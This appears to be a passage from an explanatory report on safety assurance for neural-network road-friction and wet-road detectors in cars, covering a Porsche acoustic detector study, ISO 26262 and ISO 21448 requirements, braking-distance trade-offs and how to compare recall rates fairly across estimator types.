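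The team listed the properties of tyres, roads and sound transmission that could cause a false "dry" result. There were too many combinations to manage, so experts reduced the number. They kept only the smallest and largest tyre sizes because they found no interaction between tyre dimensions and other properties that would affect the result. The team then checked the list in field tests and revised it when the listed properties could not explain an anomaly.

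The software also combines several microphones and several time steps before it reports "dry". If each sample had a 1% chance of a false "dry" and the errors were independent, three false readings in a row would occur once in a million attempts. But a new type of asphalt could cause a false "dry" in every sample, so a manufacturer cannot multiply the probabilities this way.

Burton and colleagues chose this method partly because specialists could inspect the prototypes, and because a small change in the sound could not cause a large, unexpected change in the output. They argue that this reduced the number of field tests. However, they found that the detector generalised poorly to completely new road surfaces, and that the adaptation sometimes moved the dry prototype towards the sound of a wet road. They proposed runtime checks for uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs.

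The researchers conclude that an assurance case is feasible, but recommend that a qualified third party examine it. The project targeted ASIL B, and the paper does not report external approval. It also does not settle how low the error rate has to be or when testing may stop. The researchers note that ISO 26262 assumes software that engineers can evaluate qualitatively, while ISO 21448 requires quantitative targets for each function. They expect the assurance argument to be harder to make for deep neural networks.

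A cautious friction estimate is not automatically safe in other functions. If a brake controller limited its force to what μ = 0.3 allows, a car on dry asphalt would need about 131 m to stop from 100 km/h, compared with 39 m at μ = 1.0. The conventional ABS controller, which needs no friction estimate, is a better fallback. Handing control to the driver may not help either. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who doesn't notice black ice and takes over because the automated system seems to be driving too carefully.

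### From deployment to field performance

Electronic stability control already uses state estimates to help control the brakes of ordinary cars. But its legal definition does not prescribe an estimation method, so its presence in a car is not evidence for either least squares or neural networks.

The Porsche paper comes closest to a production safety argument for a learned estimate. Burton and colleagues report that earlier versions of the detector were used to optimise chassis control, but do not say whether those versions were in series-production cars. They tested on tracks and public roads but published no error rates, so the paper describes the development process without showing how well the detector performs in the field.

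The Mercedes-Benz piston-pressure network and the Volkswagen wheel-speed network, both mentioned earlier for their computing needs, affect safety less directly. Neither is evidence of how often a network would give a dangerous friction estimate in customers' cars.

Recalls and accident investigations could provide that kind of evidence, but only if they identify the algorithm and establish that a wrong estimate, rather than a broken sensor or valve, caused the failure. A fair comparison also requires the number of cars using each type of estimator. If regulators traced two recalls to model-based estimators in 20 million cars and one to a network in 100,000 cars, the network would have fewer recalls but 100 times as many per car.
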